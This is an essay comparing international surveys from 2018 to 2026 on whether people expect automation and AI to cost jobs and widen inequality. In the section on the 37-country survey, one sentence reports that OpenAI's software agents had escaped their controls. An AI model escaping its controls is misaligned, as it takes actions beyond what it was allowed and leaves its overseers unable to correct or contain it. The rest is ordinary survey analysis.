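Wike and Stokes present the answers on government alongside OECD figures for spending on labor-market policies, which was 3.22% of gross domestic product (GDP) in Denmark, 1.45% in Germany and 0.27% in the United States. They describe this spending as investment "to help workers adapt to the new technological age". That description is too narrow because, according to the OECD's *Public spending on labour markets*, the total covers unemployment benefits as well as job centers, training, hiring subsidies and public job creation. The OECD's list does not include ordinary schooling, although Pew's question was about education as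 well as skills.

*Public expenditure on labour market programmes as a percentage of GDP* (2026), a table of OECD data from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, gives later figures that separate training from other spending on labour market programmes. It covers four of the ten countries in Pew's comparison. The last column repeats the share of the public who gave the government a lot of responsibility.

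| % of GDP, 2022 | Total | Training | Out-of-work income support and early retirement | Government "a lot" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.15 | 0.23 | 0.64 | Not asked |
| Germany | 1.30 | 0.16 | 0.78 | Not asked |
| Italy (2020) | 3.08 | 0.12 | 2.74 | 72 |
| Canada | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 57 |
| Japan | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 63 |
| United States | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 35 |

As a share of GDP, Denmark's total spending was about 11 times that of the United States, but its spending on training was only about 8 times as high. Denmark's largest item, at 0.88% of GDP, was sheltered and supported employment and rehabilitation. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, Italy had the highest total in the table, and nearly nine-tenths of it was income support.

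Total spending also rises when more people are out of work, even if policy stays the same. *Time to Activate Labour Market Policies* (2025), a brief from TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, adjusts for this by dividing spending on active programs (which exclude benefits) by the unemployment rate. The 2020 jump in spending then largely disappears. Across OECD countries, spending on training averaged 0.1% of GDP in 2023, 30% below its 2010 peak.

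Governments differ greatly in how much they spend on supporting jobseekers and people without work, but we can't tell from the spending figures whether public opinion explains those differences. Of Wike and Stokes's three examples, only the United States has both a spending figure and a poll result. In JILPT's table, Japan spent the least on training of the six countries, yet 63% of Japanese respondents said the government should have a lot of responsibility for preparing workers. They may have wanted it to do more, or they may have been thinking of schools and universities, which the government also funds.

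## What later surveys found, 2018 to 2026

Wike and Stokes had only a 2015 figure for how likely Americans thought automation was. Pew asked Americans again in December 2018, four months after the last interviews in the other nine countries, but asked about the next 30 years or so instead of the next 50. Pew Research Center's *The future of work in the automated workplace* (2019) reports that 30% said robots and computers would definitely do much of the work humans now do, and 52% said they probably would. The total of 82% is 17 points above the 2015 figure.

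The shorter horizon should have lowered the total, since anyone who expects something within 30 years should also expect it within 50. People who gave no answer can't explain the rise either, because they made up only 3% of respondents in 2015. The rest of the questionnaire, which covered many aspects of American life in 2050, may have contributed. People who have just pictured a changed country may find one more change easier to believe.

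At 82%, the United States would tie with Argentina for fourth place among the ten countries instead of coming last, and its gap with Greece would shrink from 26 points to 9. Wike and Stokes's remark that Americans were "somewhat less likely than others" to expect automation was probably not true of Americans in 2018.

A December 2018 survey also weakens the report's pairing of Americans with Italians as the least hopeful about better jobs. It found that 33% of Americans thought widespread automation would likely create many new, better-paying jobs, up from 25% in 2017 and one percentage point above the median for the other nine countries. The share expecting greater inequality stayed at 76%.

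The finding that Americans look less to government holds up better. This time Pew made respondents choose who should be *most* responsible for making sure workers have the right skills. The education system and individuals each got 39%, and employers and government each got 11%. Another 11% ranked government second. A ranking can't show how much people want from those they place lower, but it removes the earlier complication of separate questions about federal and state government.

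Americans still expected automation to affect mainly other people's jobs. Pew Research Center's *How Americans see automation and the workplace in 7 charts* reports that only 37% of employed adults thought machines would do their own type of work by 2050. The share was 52% among workers with family incomes under $30,000 and 26% among those with $75,000 or more.

Pew also asked the people who expected widespread automation whether it would be good or bad for the country, and 69% of them said bad. This means about 57% of all adults (0.82 × 0.69) both expected widespread automation and thought it would be bad. The 2018 survey has no equivalent measure for the other nine countries.

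### A milder verdict in 2019 and 2020

Pew's next international survey on the subject covered 20 publics, including six of the ten from 2018: Brazil, Canada, Italy, Japan, Poland and the United States. Pew asked whether using robots to automate jobs that humans had done in the past had mostly been good or bad for society. A median of 48% said good and 42% said bad, a much more favorable result than the 2018 answers would suggest.

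The change in countries explains a little of this. Greece and Argentina, where the largest shares had expected automation to make jobs hard to find, were not among the 20 publics. But in the five countries other than the United States in both surveys, the median share who had expected this was 75%, compared with 80% for all nine non-U.S. countries in the earlier survey.

The questions differ much more. In 2018, respondents imagined machines doing much of the work humans do and then judged particular consequences. In 2019 and 2020, respondents gave an overall verdict on automation that had already happened, without a time horizon or scenario. Someone could reasonably think both that factory robots had made goods cheaper and spared people dangerous work, and that ordinary people would struggle if machines took over most other work.

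It also matters whose interests the question is about. On another question about the past, in the American survey of December 2018, 48% said workplace automation had mostly hurt American *workers* and 22% said it had helped them. "Society" also includes customers, patients and business owners, some of whom gain when a machine replaces a worker.

Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that men, younger adults and people with more education were often more positive about AI. Similarly, in the 2018 survey, women and less educated people in several countries were more doubtful about the benefits of automation.

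### Jobs and AI in 37 countries

By 2026 Pew was asking about artificial intelligence instead of robots and computers. Richard Wike, who co-wrote the 2018 report, also co-wrote *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) with Laura Silver, Moira Fagan and Jordan Lippert. A topline from Pew Research Center (2026) gives the American version of the question, which is whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference "over the next 20 years", with "not sure" as a fourth option.

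All ten countries from 2018 took part. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February 8 and May 13, according to its report on America's image (Pew Research Center, 2026). The American figures again come from separate fieldwork, this time only weeks later. In *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, the Hungarian journalist Horváth (2026) points out that the international interviews ended before the public learned that OpenAI's software agents had escaped their controls, so opinion may have hardened since.

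TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 13% expected little difference, 9% expected more jobs and 25% were not sure. "Fewer jobs" was the most common answer in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were Nigeria, where 27% expected more jobs and 26% fewer, and Thailand and the Philippines, where "not sure" was the most common answer.

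Sky TG24's *Quanti temono che l'IA rubi posti di lavoro?* (2026) reported this as majorities in 34 countries foreseeing high risks to employment. That cannot be right, because a median of 46% means that in at least 19 countries no more than 46% expected fewer jobs.

Among the countries from the 2018 comparison, the United States had the highest share of people expecting fewer jobs, at 71%. Only Australia and South Korea, which were not in that comparison, were higher, both at 76%. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 68% for Greece and 61% for Canada. The share was 59% in Poland, according to PCh24.pl's *Polska w czołówce „globalnego lęku" przed AI?* (2026), and 55% in Italy, according to Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, il 55% degli italiani teme una perdita di posti*. It was 50% in Hungary and 49% in Japan. "Fewer jobs"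 was also the most common answer in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, but none of them is on the list of countries with the highest shares, which ends with France at 60%.

Pew also asked whether AI would widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor. In every country more people expected it to widen than to narrow. The share expecting a wider gap was 54% in South Korea, 46% in the United States, 42% in Greece and 41% in Canada, and Parkiet's *Polska w czołówce globalnego lęku przed AI* (2026) puts Poland at 38%. In most countries no more than 10% thought AI would narrow the gap.

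### Pessimism and national income

In 2018, results from the emerging economies fell within the range of those from the rich ones on every question about automation. In 2026, people in high-income countries were generally more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs and increase inequality. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported a similar division in a separate 15-country poll by Public First, where fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs were especially strong in advanced economies.

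Uncertainty explains part of the difference. Within many middle-income countries, richer and more educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people more often said they were not sure. But uncertainty can't explain all of it, because Nigerians who foresaw a change were almost evenly split between expecting more jobs and expecting fewer, while 14 times as many Americans expected fewer jobs as expected more.

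In The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), Fagan suggests that awareness matters. She notes that people in wealthier countries are more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI, and that people who have are more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs. This may help explain the gap between rich and middle-income countries, but not the differences among rich ones. More than half of Japanese respondents had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 48% of Americans, yet Americans were 22 points more likely to expect fewer jobs. TechSpot also suggests that people in wealthy regions fear for white-collar jobs in particular. This is plausible, but the question did not cover which jobs would be lost.

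The 2026 pattern does not prove that Wike and Stokes were wrong to say "alike". Many of the middle-income countries in the later survey, such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh, were not part of the 2018 comparison. Respondents in 2018 also had no "not sure" option. A contrast between rich and poorer countries could have existed in 2018 without showing up in the small group of countries compared then, or it could have developed as AI spread.

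### The American rise from 2024 to 2026

Pew had asked the question about AI and jobs before only in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The later survey included 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 7-point rise.

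Most of the change came from declines in the share expecting little difference, from 14% to 10%, and the share who were unsure, from 16% to 14%. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%.

| % of Americans expecting fewer jobs | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 61 | 73 |
| Ages 30–49 | 66 | 74 |
| Ages 50–64 | 69 | 72 |
| Ages 65 and over | 58 | 63 |

Views changed the most among adults under 30. In 2015, younger Americans were more likely than older ones to doubt that machines would do much of the work. By 2026, those under 30 were 10 percentage points more likely than people aged 65 and over to expect AI to cause job losses. Young adults were also more likely than older adults to expect this in several other countries, including Canada, France, India and Indonesia.

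### Worry, asked directly

People in a country can expect heavy job losses without being especially worried about AI. In 2026, South Korea tied for the highest figure on expected job losses, but in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with about half of people in the United States, Italy, Brazil and Greece. The Pew question covered every use of AI, so it doesn't show how South Koreans felt about AI and work in particular.

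The International Social Survey Programme is a long-running collaboration in which research institutes in many countries ask the same questions. It asked how worried people were that "in the next 10 years" machines, computer programs and AI would take over many of the jobs done by humans. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports the results for 29 countries, including eight of the ten in Pew's 2018 survey. Argentina and Brazil are the two missing.

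On average, about 60% were very or somewhat worried. The share was about 68% in the United States, among the highest in Greece, and among the lowest in Finland, at roughly 43%. These results measure worry directly, which the 2018 survey did not do outside the United States, and they make the word "worries" in Wike and Stokes's title easier to defend. But the fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so the results can't show how worried people were in 2018, and some of the differences between countries may reflect when the interviews took place.

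The Philippines had the highest share of worried people, about 82%. Yet in Pew's 2026 survey, Filipinos were more likely to be unsure what AI would do to jobs than to expect fewer of them. People can worry because they don't know what will happen, so the high "not sure" figures in middle-income countries are not evidence that people there are calm.

Bautista and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in attitudes lay between countries, as opposed to among people in the same country. For worry about jobs and two other questions, on driverless cars and robotic surgery, it was only about 5% to 7%. On the usual formula for yes-or-no outcomes, that share equals

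*s*² ÷ (*s*² + 3.29),

where *s* is the standard deviation between countries, measured in log-odds, and 3.29 stands for the variation among individuals. A share of 5% to 7% gives an *s* of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Around an average of 60%, this would put about two-thirds of countries between 50% and 70%. Differences between countries can therefore be quite visible in a chart even when nationality says little about any one person's opinion.

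The 2018 results look similar on a simpler calculation, which divides the variance of the country percentages by *p*(1 − *p*), the total variance when an average share *p* gives an answer. For trouble finding jobs, the nine countries average 80% and the result is

0.0037 ÷ (0.80 × 0.20) ≈ 0.02,

or 2%. For economic efficiency, where the countries differed most, it is 6%. The two methods use different scales, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But most of the disagreement about automation in 2018 was also among people living in the same country.

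### Why the results do not form a trend

| Survey | What people judged | Horizon | Answers offered | Countries shared with 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2018: likelihood | Whether robots and computers will do much of the work | 50 years | Definitely or probably will; probably or definitely will not | Nine, plus the US from 2015 |
| Pew, 2018: consequences | What would follow if they could | None | Likely; not likely | Nine, plus the US from 2017 for three of four items |
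| Pew, December 2018: likelihood | Whether robots and computers will do much of the work | About 30 years | Same four as in 2018 | US |
| Pew, 2019–20 | Effect on society of using robots to automate jobs | None; looks back | Good thing; bad thing | Six |
| Pew, 2026 | Effect of AI on the number of jobs | 20 years | More; fewer; not much difference; not sure | Ten |
| International Social Survey Programme, 2022–26 | Worry that machines, programs and AI will take over many jobs | 10 years | Five levels of worry | Eight |

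The American figures from 2018 and 2024 are not directly comparable because they come from different questions. In December 2018, 82% expected machines to do much of the work, and in 2024, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The 2018 question did not mention job losses, and the 2024 question also let respondents say they were not sure.

The share of Americans who expected inequality to grow fell from 76% in December 2018 to 46% in 2026, although Americans became more pessimistic about AI and jobs between 2024 and 2026. Respondents in 2018 had to suppose that machines did most human jobs, while those in 2026 could decide for themselves how far AI would go and had more ways to avoid a prediction. The drop is therefore not evidence that Americans had become less concerned about inequality.

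In 2018, a median of 80% expected people to have trouble finding jobs, while in 2026 a median of 46% expected fewer jobs. For the same reason, the lower figure does not show that fear of automation declined. Pew would have to repeat the 2018 questions, preferably in the same countries and with the same interview methods, to measure a change.

The order of the countries changed less than the percentages between 2018 and 2026. Of the six countries outside the United States with a 2026 figure above, Greece was the most pessimistic about jobs in both years and Canada was second, with Hungary and Japan at the bottom. Italy, Poland, Hungary and Japan were within a point of each other in 2018, so their order that year means little. But Greece's lead was large in both years, which suggests that its pessimism in 2018 was not just an effect of that year's questionnaire.
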